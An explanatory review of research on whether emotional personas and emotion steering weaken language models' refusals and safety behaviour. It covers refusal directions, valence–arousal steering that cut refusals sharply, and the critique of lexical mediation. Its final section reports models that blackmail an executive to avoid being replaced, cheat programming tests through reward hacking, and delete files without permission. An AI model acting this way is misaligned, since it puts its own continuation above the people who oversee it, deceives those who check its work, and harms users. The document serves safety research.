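# Can Users Exploit a Language Model's Emotional Persona to Weaken Its Safety Behaviour?

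## Emotional personas, refusals and who can change them

A language model's *persona* is the character it plays when it answers, including that character's traits, tone and values. A language model by itself only predicts text. Developers of chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude train them further to predict what one particular character, a helpful and harmless AI assistant, would write next. This character is called the *Assistant persona*. An *emotional persona* is one with a marked emotional disposition or state, such as warm, anxious, desperate or calm, whether or not the model feels anything.

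The Assistant's character includes refusing some requests, such as those for help with a violent crime. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Developers, businesses and users can all alter a model's emotional tone, sometimes with a single sentence. This raises the question of whether a user could do so deliberately to weaken the model's refusals or make it act less safely in other ways.

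Researchers use the word "persona" loosely. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, acknowledge that the field has no precise definition and use the word to mean a behavioural disposition that can be scored with a written rubric. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more strictly as whatever persists across one speaker's documents, above all the values, so someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona. This distinction between tone and values matters for refusals. If warmth is only a manner of speaking, changing it should leave refusals unchanged. But if a model links tone to values, so that it writes warm characters as more yielding, a user who changes the tone also changes some of the values. Most experiments on emotional personas in effect test how closely the two are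 linked.

### Where the characters come from

Language models are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of mostly human writing. Predicting what the real and invented people in that collection write requires some grasp of what they are like. For example, a model continuing a story about a man whose former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he wants has to predict what his ambition will make him do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the pretrained model to an author who can write many characters. The second stage, post-training, rewards replies that are helpful, accurate and harmless. On the paper's account, this stage selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it.

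Several measurements fit this account. Moskvoretskii and colleagues searched an open model, OLMo-3-7B, at successive points in its pretraining for internal patterns corresponding to evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Usable patterns appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though humour took far longer to develop than evil. Patterns from early in pretraining still changed the behaviour of the finished chat model. Emotion seems to follow the same course. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could read emotion from the internals of pretrained models as well as from those of their post-trained versions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and found that nearly the same dimensions distinguish characters in both. They conclude that post-training steers a model towards the Assistant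 but "only loosely tethers" it there.

The other characters remain available after post-training, and the Assistant draws on them. Marks and colleagues point to emotional outbursts that developers probably didn't want. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning appeared to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in the post-training of Claude, Anthropic's own model, that would directly reward such expressions. They suggest that the model predicts what a person in the Assistant's position would say.

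Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour its persona explains. Researchers have used automated search to find near-gibberish strings that can also make a model comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to see what character such a string would suggest. Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to faults in how the model renders the Assistant, rather than to a change of character. A jailbreak that contains emotional language may therefore work without changing the persona.

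### Whose emotion is it?

Suppose a frightened student asks a chat model to write a scene in which an angry general threatens a clerk. The model's emotional persona is the voice it uses itself, such as a calm or affectionate tone when it introduces the scene, and is separate from both the student's fear and the general's anger. The model also infers roughly who is writing, in this case probably a stressed student with harmless intentions. Rewording the request in an experiment can change any of these, and often changes more than one.

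Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tried to separate the user's emotion from the model's in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote eight messages in which the user's mood should differ from the mood of a good reply, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless. They measured emotion vectors (internal patterns associated with text about a given emotion) at the end of the user's message and just before the reply. The two readings barely correlated, at 0.11. The later reading predicted the emotional content of the reply better, with a correlation of 0.87 against 0.59 for the earlier one. In this small sample, an upset user did not simply make the model write as an upset character.

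But the same study found no patterns reserved for the Assistant's emotions. The model used one set of patterns for whoever was speaking and a separate set for the other party, including when the speakers were "Person 1" and "Person 2". Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), explains that when Claude writes a story, the patterns follow the story's character for a while and may then return to Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues also couldn't find a convincing pattern that held a speaker's mood steadily through a conversation. A high desperation reading therefore doesn't establish that the model is playing a desperate Assistant. Researchers also have to look at who is speaking and how the model behaves over several turns.

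How a model represents its user can also affect whether it refuses. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained a small tool to read and edit the internals of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It covers 13 user attributes, with perceived emotional state and perceived intent listed separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the perceived intent from adversarial towards benign cut refusals from 98% to 62% on the same harmful requests. Random edits of equal size and an edit to the user's perceived gender had much smaller effects. In another test on the same model, the intent reading alone predicted with 88% accuracy which of 390 prompts the model would refuse.

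Similarly, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *User awareness in frontier models* that some large commercial models can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a recognised AI researcher.

In Holmov and colleagues' models, the direction from "adversarial" to "benign" nearly coincides with the direction from "hostile" to "conversational", so the user's manner and apparent motives are hard to separate inside the model. This confounds studies of emotional appeals. If a tearful request succeeds where a blunt one fails, the model may have taken on a softer character, or its character may be unchanged and its estimate of the user's motives may have become more favourable.

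### Activations, steering and the refusal direction

The "internal patterns" above are directions in a space of numbers. A model splits text into small pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers called *activations*, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number.

To find the direction for a trait, researchers commonly collect activations from text that shows the trait (set *A*) and from text that lacks it or shows the opposite (set *B*), and subtract one average from the other:

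$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} h_j$$

Here each *h* is the activation for one example. In a made-up case with two dimensions instead of thousands, two anxious passages have activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), which average (5, 6), and two calm passages have activations (1, 1) and (3, 3), which average (2, 2). The difference *v* is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing *v* by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1 that points from calm to anxious.

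*Steering* means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes, which changes its behaviour without any retraining. In the form that Moskvoretskii and colleagues use,

$$h' = h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where *μ* is the typical length of an activation at that layer and *c* sets the strength as a fraction of it. Take a new request with activation (2, 1), let *μ* be 5 and *c* be 0.5. The push is 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.5, 2), and the new activation is (3.5, 3). To measure how anxious an activation is, one multiplies it by the arrow, entry by entry, and adds up. The reading was 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 before the push and is 4.5 after it. A negative *c* would have moved the activation towards calm.

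Steering too strongly ruins the output because it pushes the activations to values they never reach in ordinary use. Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose steering strengths that kept the text coherent. When they built their directions, they also had a second model score every sample for coherence and discarded those that failed.

Refusal also corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the same subtraction to harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the part of the activations that lies along this *refusal direction* made the models refuse less often and give unsafe answers, while adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions.

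Later work still finds this effect but no longer attributes it to a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, that all control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted 11 directions from 11 sets of requests, including hate speech, requests too vague to answer and requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same result, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together. The directions differed mostly in the style of refusal they produced.

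*Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues in 2025 that separated a direction for harmfulness from the direction for refusal. Under some jailbreaks, a model still represents a request as harmful but answers it anyway. In principle, an emotional persona could make a request seem less harmful to the model, or it could make the character less likely to refuse a request that seems just as harmful as before.

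### Who can reach what

Whether any of this helps a user depends on which parts of the system the user can access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev's presentation on adversarial machine learning, hosted by the institute, lists the capabilities as query access and control over the training set, the model or its source code. Four levels of access cover the cases for emotional personas.

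| Who | What they can change | Experiments that fit their case |
|---|---|---|
| A user who types | The words of the conversation, including any request for a role or a tone | Single requests and long conversations |
| A deployer | The system prompt, the standing instructions that a business places ahead of each conversation | Roles and tones set in the system prompt |
| A customer who fine-tunes | The model's parameters (its weights), by way of extra training examples | Models retrained to be warmer, colder or more emotional |
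| A holder of the weights | Everything, including the activations during a reply | Steering |

One person can have more than one level of access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has its weights, and a programmer who pays for direct access to a commercial model usually writes the system prompt too.

Model developers intend instructions lower in the hierarchy to have little power. OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, tells the model to follow developers and users unless an instruction falls into a category that calls for refusal or a safe partial answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that hard safety boundaries outrank whatever a user asks. Under these rules, a user may ask for a tender or furious assistant and get one, but its refusals should not change. Experiments have to establish whether this holds in practice.

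Steering experiments, which change a model's activations directly, are the furthest from what an ordinary user can do. They can show that a direction in the activations influences refusals, but not whether any prompt could move the activations as far or in the same way. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt that a prompt could. It distinguishes the "system persona" a model adopts from the "user persona" it attributes to the person typing, and reports that editing the user persona inside the model shifted refusals more than describing the user in words did. People who can steer a model also have little need to exploit emotion, since, as Holmov and colleagues note of their own method, anyone with that much access already has stronger attacks available, such as fine-tuning. For this question, steering is useful for explaining effects that someone has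 also observed through plain text.

Fine-tuning matters even for users who can't retrain a model themselves, because a company may have retrained the one they use to be warm. They can then exploit any weakening of its safety behaviour that this training caused. Some users will encounter the weakened behaviour without seeking it. Vassilev's presentation defines misuse as *deliberately* circumventing the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. By this definition, a lonely person whose long conversation leads a chatbot to depart from its usual persona is not misusing it, though the result may be just as harmful.

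### What a refusal rate can hide

The most common measure is the *refusal rate*, the share of requests that the model declines. Most studies compute it on harmful requests. *Harmful compliance* is substantive help given to a harmful request. *Over-refusal* is declining or failing to answer a harmless request. Many scoring schemes count any response to a harmful request that isn't a refusal as harmful compliance, whether or not it gives substantive help. Joad and colleagues, for instance, sort every response into "refused" or "complied".

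Suppose someone tests a model with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, then repeats the test after each of two changes to its emotional persona.

| Outcome | Original model | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: refused | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Harmful requests: substantive help | 8 | 10 | 38 |
| Harmful requests: incoherent or beside the point | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| Harmless requests: answered | 94 | 66 | 96 |
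| Harmless requests: refused | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Harmless requests: incoherent or beside the point | 1 | 30 | 1 |

Both changes lower the refusal rate from 90% to 60%. Change B makes the model more dangerous, since it now helps with 38 harmful requests, up from 8. Change A mostly breaks the model. Two-way scoring would show compliance under A rising from 10% to 40%, but the number of harmful requests the model actually helps with rises only from 8 to 10, a difference that chance could easily produce in a sample this small. The damage is clear from the harmless requests, where over-refusal under A rises from 6% to 34%, nearly all of it garbled text. A study would miss this if it left out harmless requests or counted only explicit refusals among them.

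Finer labels help. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that process video and speech, uses a judge model to sort responses into refusals, answers that show awareness of the danger, unsafe answers, and failures unrelated to safety. Arditi and colleagues reported separate scores for whether the text contained stock refusal phrases and whether it was safe.

Detecting refusals by searching for stock phrases is particularly error-prone with emotional personas. A model in a tender or distressed voice may refuse by pleading with the user or changing the subject, and a program that searches for "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" will score that as compliance. The refusals that Joad and colleagues produced by steering already ranged from citing policy to asking for more context and softly deflecting. Unless a human or a capable judge model has read the answers, part of any reported drop in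 refusals may be a change of phrasing.

Percentages also depend on how researchers chose the requests. Joad and colleagues built their main test set from equal numbers of cases the unaltered model had got right and wrong, so its refusal rate was 50% by design. This lets the rate rise or fall substantially, but the 50% figure doesn't measure how often the model refuses in ordinary use. If a model already refuses 98% of a test set, a persona can raise that rate by no more than two percentage points.

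## Refusal when emotion is steered inside the model

Someone with access to a model's weights can make it write more or less emotionally without changing the prompt. Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, did this to three open chat models and counted their refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing the activations towards more intense emotion cut refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. Pushing them the other way raised refusals of harmless questions from 8% to 86%. Their explanation concerns the words that begin a refusal, and they argue that it also accounts for the effects of emotional prompts. If they are right, the explanation is also relevant to users who can only write prompts.

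### How the axes are found

Psychologists often describe an emotion with two numbers. *Valence* is how pleasant it is, and *arousal* is how intense or activated it is. Excitement is high on both and sadness is low on both.

To find these dimensions inside a model, Sun and colleagues started from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people have labelled with 27 emotions, and computed an emotion vector for each label. They also asked each model to rate the 27 labels for valence and arousal on a scale from −1 to 1, and averaged its answers to three wordings of the question. Llama gave excitement 0.87 for valence and 0.93 for arousal, and gave sadness −0.80 and −0.60. They then reduced the emotion vectors to their principal components, the few directions along which the vectors differ most, and looked for the weights *w* that best predict the ratings from those components:

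$$\min_{w}\; \sum_{e=1}^{27}\left(r_e - w\cdot z_e\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here *r* is an emotion's rating and *z* is its position on the principal components. The last term, which makes this a ridge regression, keeps the weights small to guard against overfitting the 27 data points. Multiplying each component by its weight and adding the results gives a direction in the activations. Separate fits produce the valence and arousal axes.

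The axes match human judgement fairly well. The positions of 44,728 words along them correlate with people's ratings of those words. When the researchers replaced the models' ratings with human ones, the valence axis hardly changed, and its cosine similarity to the original was above 0.9 at every layer of all three models.

Arousal is less secure than valence. Llama gave only two of the 27 emotions, sadness and disappointment, an arousal below zero, and both are unpleasant. Calm isn't on the list. Steering a model towards "low arousal" may therefore produce something closer to dejection than to calm. When the models wrote about neutral subjects, raising arousal lifted the measured arousal of the text by 0.50, but lowering it reduced the measure by only 0.16. Raising valence lifted measured arousal by 0.49, almost as much as raising arousal did.

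### What happened to refusals

Sun and colleagues measured refusals of harmful requests using HarmBench. They also used OKTest and XSTest, which contain harmless requests that sound alarming, such as asking how to kill a computer process. Refusing these harmless requests is over-refusal.

The strongest reduction in arousal raised Llama's refusals from 20% to 86% on OKTest and from 8% to 86% on XSTest. This hardly made the model safer, since it now refused most innocent questions. The strongest increase in arousal cut refusals on HarmBench from 87% to 5%. Valence had a weaker and less regular effect. Lowering it at first raised HarmBench refusals to 94%, but the most extreme reduction cut them to 30%. The researchers attribute this drop to the extra arousal that strong valence steering produces.

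Nine random directions served as controls, and none changed the refusal rate by more than two or three percentage points. This is puzzling for the three that lay in the plane spanned by the valence and arousal axes. Every direction in that plane mixes valence and arousal, and most contain enough arousal that the refusal rate should have changed.

The effect also appeared in two models from another family, though less strongly. The table shows refusal rates on HarmBench. Brackets show the share of broken output (text unlike the model's normal output) where the comparison includes it.

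| Model | Unsteered | Strongest fall in arousal | Strongest rise in arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | about 94% | about 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5% (2.0% broken) | 97.0% (0.5% broken) | 67.0% (17.0% broken) |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5% (1.0% broken) | 95.5% (0.5% broken) | 67.0% (0.5% broken) |

The most trustworthy result is from Qwen3-14B, where refusal fell by 22.5 points with almost no damage to the text. Refusal fell by the same amount in Qwen3-8B, but broken output rose by 15 points, which could account for most of the drop.

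Llama's fall to 5% calls for caution. Llama still refused 59.5% of the harmful requests at two-thirds of the maximum steering strength, so most of the drop happens in the last third of the range. The evidence that output quality held up comes from much milder steering. Broken output stayed below 2% up to a little under half the maximum. Scores on a mathematics test stayed within about a point of normal at roughly a fifth of the maximum, where refusals had fallen by only four points. The 5% figure also counts refusals and does not measure how often Llama gave harmful answers.

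The results of steering single emotions are hard to reconcile with the arousal account. Sun and colleagues added the vectors for anger, disgust, excitement, fear, joy and sadness to Llama one at a time. All six raised refusals on HarmBench, from 86.5% to between 92.5% and 98.5%. Sadness, a low-arousal emotion, had the largest effect, as the theory predicts. But Llama had rated excitement the most intense of 27 emotions and one of the most pleasant, so either its intensity or its pleasantness should have lowered refusals. Instead, excitement raised them to 93.8%, and joy raised them to 95.5%. Perhaps the six vectors share some component, such as the difference between emotional and plain writing, that raises refusals whatever the emotion.

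### Lexical mediation

Sun and colleagues propose that a direction fitted to words like "joy" and "grief" affects refusals through vocabulary, a mechanism they call *lexical mediation*. A model writes one token at a time, and its refusals nearly always open in the same few ways. In Llama, 83.4% of refusals began with "I", compared with 4.6% of compliant answers. The phrase "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of refusals and in no compliant answer, while compliant answers more often began with "Here" or "Yes". Emotional steering that happened to make "I can't" less likely and "Here" more likely would therefore reduce refusals, even if the model still represented the request as harmful.

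The researchers tracked this with the log-odds of the two kinds of opening:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{P(\text{refusal openings})}{P(\text{compliance openings})}$$

On HarmBench, the log-odds moved steadily with arousal, and refusals moved with them.

| Change in arousal, as a share of the strongest tested | Change in log-odds | Probability of a refusal opening | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
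| −67% | +5.20 | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| −22% | +1.89 | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| None | 0 | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| +22% | −2.18 | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| +67% | −5.63 | 65.4% | 59.5% |

A drop of 5.63 divides the odds of refusal by about 279, yet refusals fell by only 27 percentage points. This is possible because the effect on each request depends on how likely a refusal was to begin with. Suppose for simplicity that an answer can open only with a refusal or with compliance. If the chance of refusal starts at 99.99%, the odds are 9,999 to 1. Dividing by 279 leaves about 36 to 1, which is still a 97% chance. If the chance starts at 95%, the odds are 19 to 1, and dividing by 279 leaves about 0.07 to 1, or a 6% chance.

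So Llama stops refusing borderline requests first. If every HarmBench request had started at the average 89.6% probability of opening with a refusal, steering would have cut that probability to about 3%. The average after steering was 65.4%, so Llama must have been close to certain to refuse most of the requests beforehand, and it mainly stopped refusing those it was already close to answering.

The opening words of an answer also seem to matter when models are steered for other purposes. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) compared the next-word predictions of steered and unsteered models over the course of an answer. The difference was largest in the first few tokens and then shrank, particularly when the request was harmful.

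The positions of the words themselves give less support. On average, refusal words sit at −0.011 on Sun and colleagues' valence axis and −0.007 on their arousal axis, while compliance words sit at +0.012 and roughly zero. The two groups therefore differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal. Lexical mediation would then predict that valence steering has the stronger effect on refusals, and in the experiments arousal did. (The paper also gives the angle between the groups as 256°, which would make the difference mostly one of arousal, but the averages imply an angle of about 197°.)

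### Freezing the key words

Refusals and their opening words unsurprisingly increase and decrease together, since a refusal has to begin somehow. To test whether the words cause the refusals, Sun and colleagues froze the scores of 21 refusal and compliance tokens at their unsteered values at every step of the answer, leaving everything else free to change. They ran this with no steering and with mild steering towards lower arousal, which normally increases refusals.

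| Llama's refusals on HarmBench | Unsteered | Steered | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words free | 86.5% | 90.0% | +3.5 points |
| 21 key words frozen | 26.0% | 44.0% | +18.0 points |

Freezing 21 random tokens had no effect. The researchers conclude that the probabilities of the key words are "constitutive" of refusal, meaning that they are part of refusal itself.

That may be right, but lexical mediation is a different claim, which concerns the last column. If steering worked only through these 21 words, freezing them would have made the steered and unsteered models refuse equally often. Instead, the gap between them widened from 3.5 points to 18, even though refusal fell sharply.

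A ceiling effect explains some of the widening, because a model that already refuses 86.5% of requests has much less room to refuse more than one that refuses 26%. Comparing odds partly corrects for this. Steering multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.4 with all words free and by about 2.2 with the key words frozen, so the effect did not shrink on this measure either. The comparison also rests on very few cases. The reported rates are consistent with a test set of 200 requests, in which 3.5 percentage points is seven requests.

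The unsteered column contains a more serious problem. Freezing words at their unsteered values should change nothing in an unsteered model, yet refusals fell by 60 points. The frozen scores must have differed from the ones the model would have computed at that step. This could happen if, for example, the researchers recorded the scores once at the start of the answer and reused them throughout, because the score for "can't" should be very different as the second word than as the first. Whatever the cause, freezing disrupts refusals by itself, so we can't tell from either the 26% or the 44% how much of the steering passes through the key words.

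A better test would first confirm that freezing the words leaves the unsteered model unchanged. It would then steer towards *higher* arousal, the direction that matters for safety because it lowers refusals, and check whether freezing brings refusals back.

Sun and colleagues don't claim that vocabulary is the only mechanism, and there is evidence of others. Disabling the 500 neurons most aligned with refusal words lowered refusals by only about five points, so the effect must be spread widely across the network. Steering may also change how a model represents the request. When Xiong and colleagues steered models for purposes unrelated to emotion, about 60% of harmful requests moved to the harmless side of a boundary drawn through a two-dimensional map of the activations. Such maps distort distances, so the percentage is only suggestive.

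Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, offer cleaner evidence that emotional steering can work without changing any words. They had models describe two meaningless "zones", then fed the finished text back in and steered valence only while the model processed the passages about one zone. With the steering off again, they asked which zone the model would continue in. In five of seven open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, more positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. The visible text was the same in every condition and only the model's stored computations differed, so changes in wording can't explain the result. However, choosing a zone is very different from refusing a request.

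### Is emotion special?

Steering in any direction might disrupt refusals, in which case the emotion would be incidental. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) steered models in random directions and found that harmful compliance rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. Across 1,000 random directions and 100 harmful requests, compliance averaged 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. They counted incoherent answers as safe, so garbled text doesn't explain the increase. Llama's score on a test of general knowledge fell by less than 1% under the steering.

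They also tried directions that correspond to recognisable concepts, most of them innocuous. These averaged 4.6% on Llama too, and 817 of the 1,000 produced at least one harmful answer. No direction worked on more than 35 of the 100 requests, and success on one kind of request did not reliably predict success on others. A company screening its steering vectors for safety would therefore have to test each one on a wide range of requests.

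These findings conflict less than they seem to with Sun and colleagues' flat random controls. The two teams scaled their steering differently and measured different things, but both found that typical random steering changes the outcome by a few points. Steering arousal changed refusals in Llama by around 80 points, far more than random steering did in either study.

Other meaningful directions can also have large effects, though. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, and counted incomprehensible answers separately. With plain harmful requests, steering usually changed attack success by less than 15 percentage points. Combined with simple, well-known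 jailbreaks, it raised attack success by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made models less safe, but a vector for coordinating with other AIs surprisingly made them safer.

A vector's angle to the refusal direction predicted how strongly the vector affected attack success much better than its name did. Under one of the jailbreaks, the angle explained at least 85% of the variation in this effect in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest. However, when Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector along the refusal direction, the average effect shrank by only 11% to 25%. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, as the work on refusal cones found, or that later layers rebuild the part they removed.

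Arousal fits this pattern poorly. In Llama, the refusal direction is nearly perpendicular to the valence–arousal plane (86.5°), and the slight overlap is mostly with valence, so arousal must affect refusals mainly in some other way. Steering arousal also reduces refusals much less than steering the refusal direction itself. At the same strength, the refusal direction brought refusals on HarmBench down to 2%, while arousal left them at 59.5%.

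Different negative emotions also have different effects. In Tagliabue, Dung and Berg's (2026) *The Pain Axis*, a "pain" vector led Qwen 2.5 models to choose harmful deletions far more often than a fear vector of the same size did. Steering emotion is one of many ways to shift a model's safety behaviour from the inside, and the size of the shift depends heavily on the emotional direction and the method used to derive it.

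### Products that steer for tone

A company could use steering to give a chatbot a mood that readers would notice. For *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people. Moderate steering reliably strengthened the intended emotion and left the text easy to understand. The effect was strongest for disgust and fear and very weak for surprise. The team chose an "uncensored" variant of Llama 3 because it responded well to steering, so the study can't show how steering affects refusals.

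Xiong and colleagues studied that problem, but they did not steer for emotion. In their study, the developer steers the model for a harmless purpose, and the user can only send text. A vector that made models more willing to answer ordinary questions raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmful compliance from 2% to 38.5% on 400 HarmBench requests. Another vector encouraged answers in JSON, a data format with no obvious connection to safety, and raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful compliance from 0% to 11.5%. An answer in JSON typically opens with a bracket rather than with a refusal such as "I can't".

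The steered models were also easier to attack deliberately. An automated method that rewords harmful requests succeeded 77% of the time against the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, 89% against the JSON version and 95% against the more willing version. In a preliminary test, the researchers reduced the damage by including harmful requests among the examples they used to build the vector.

A company that steers for emotional tone should expect a risk of the same kind, and can't judge that risk from the name of the mood. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, making Llama livelier reduced refusals when they used the arousal axis but increased them when they used the excitement vector. Lowering arousal to make a chatbot sound subdued could make it refuse harmless questions. The company would need to repeat its refusal tests on the steered model, with both harmful and harmless requests, at the steering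 strength it plans to use. Customers could exploit any remaining weakness without knowing that the model was steered.

These results are much weaker evidence about what a user can do with an ordinary, unsteered chatbot, where typed emotion doesn't necessarily increase compliance. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *EmoRSS* that adding expressions of distress to requests shifted Llama-3.1-8B's first word towards refusal by 0.73 on a log-odds scale. Sun and colleagues also found that placing negative emotional sentences before requests increased refusals.

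## Blackmail, cheating and destructive actions under emotion steering

A model can refuse every harmful request and still act unsafely. The risk is greatest for agents, which carry out tasks on their own using email, files or other software. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation made it more likely to blackmail someone and to cheat at programming. But in the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic reported that steering towards peacefulness made that model more likely to do damage, such as deleting files without permission. Steering a model towards calm therefore does not always make it safer. Researchers also disagree about whether the vectors used for steering represent emotions at all.

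### The 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words and had Claude write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, 205,200 stories in all. The instructions banned the emotion word and its synonyms. The researchers then recorded Claude's activations as it read the stories, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The usual subtraction, here of the average across all emotions from the average for one, gave a direction *d*, which they then cleaned up:

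$$v = d - \sum_k (d \cdot p_k)\,p_k$$

The *p* are the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues. Subtracting the components of *d* along these directions removes variation unrelated to emotion. If *d* were (3, 4) and the only neutral direction were (1, 0), the emotion vector would be (0, 4).

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol, and only the dose varied. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" reading just before Claude's reply rose and the "calm" reading fell.

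Emotion steering also influences Claude's choices. The researchers had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then used the results to give each activity a score similar to a chess rating. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with "blissful" while Claude read an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

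Similar vectors exist in other models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B before any post-training. The main dimension of the vectors correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.72, against 0.81 in Claude. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models. The correlation for arousal depended on which model wrote the stories, reaching 0.45 with one but never exceeding 0.21 with the other. An "emotion vector" therefore partly reflects the text used to build it. Neither replication tested whether the vectors change behaviour.

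### Blackmail

In the blackmail test, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the inbox that the company is about to replace it with another AI system, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the released model rarely does.

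The "desperate" vector first became active when Claude read other people's desperate emails, including one from the executive begging a colleague to keep quiet. It spiked when Claude reasoned that only seven minutes remained and chose blackmail, then returned to normal when Claude went back to routine emails. Steering towards "desperate" increased blackmail, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports blackmail rates of 72% with steering towards desperation and away from calm, and 0% with the opposite steering.

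Anger had a less regular effect. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but strong steering led Claude to expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. The blackmail rate therefore fell, but the behaviour was no safer. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, which suggests that some unpleasant emotions restrain the model.

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar test on the open model Gemma 3 12B. The test used a "desperate versus calm" direction built from 20 pairs of sentences, and also checked whether the output still made sense. Mild steering towards calm cut blackmail from 67% to 13%, and every output stayed coherent. Steering towards desperation raised it to 80%, but a fifth of the outputs were incoherent, and with 15 to 20 runs per condition the increase is only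 two or three cases. Doubling the strength towards calm eliminated blackmail and left 73% of outputs coherent, whereas steering at that strength along four random directions produced nonsense. The experiment supports the calming effect, at least in one scenario, much better than the effect of desperation.

### Cheating in a composed voice

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested *reward hacking*, passing a task's tests without doing the task as intended. In one case, Claude had to write a program that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first attempt was correct but too slow. Claude then noticed that the test lists all shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that works only for such lists. The "desperate" reading started low, rose after each failure, spiked when Claude considered cheating and fell once the shortcut passed the tests.

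Across a set of similar tasks, steering towards "calm" reduced cheating, while steering away from "calm" increased it just as much as steering towards "desperate" did. Steering away from "calm" also produced outbursts in capital letters and open talk of cheating, but with steering towards "desperate", the text sometimes showed no sign of emotion and the reasoning read as composed and methodical.

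This is possible because an emotion vector can affect a model's actions separately from its tone. Post-training may help to separate the two. In Sonnet 4.5 it reduced the activity of intense emotions such as "exasperated", and a model trained to sound composed might keep that tone while making different choices. The post-training explanation is speculative, but the result means that a calm-sounding persona is weak evidence of safe behaviour. It also means that a user who gets a chatbot to *sound* desperate hasn't necessarily produced the internal change that increased cheating.

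The study lists sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as a third behaviour that emotion vectors influence.

### When calm makes a model less careful

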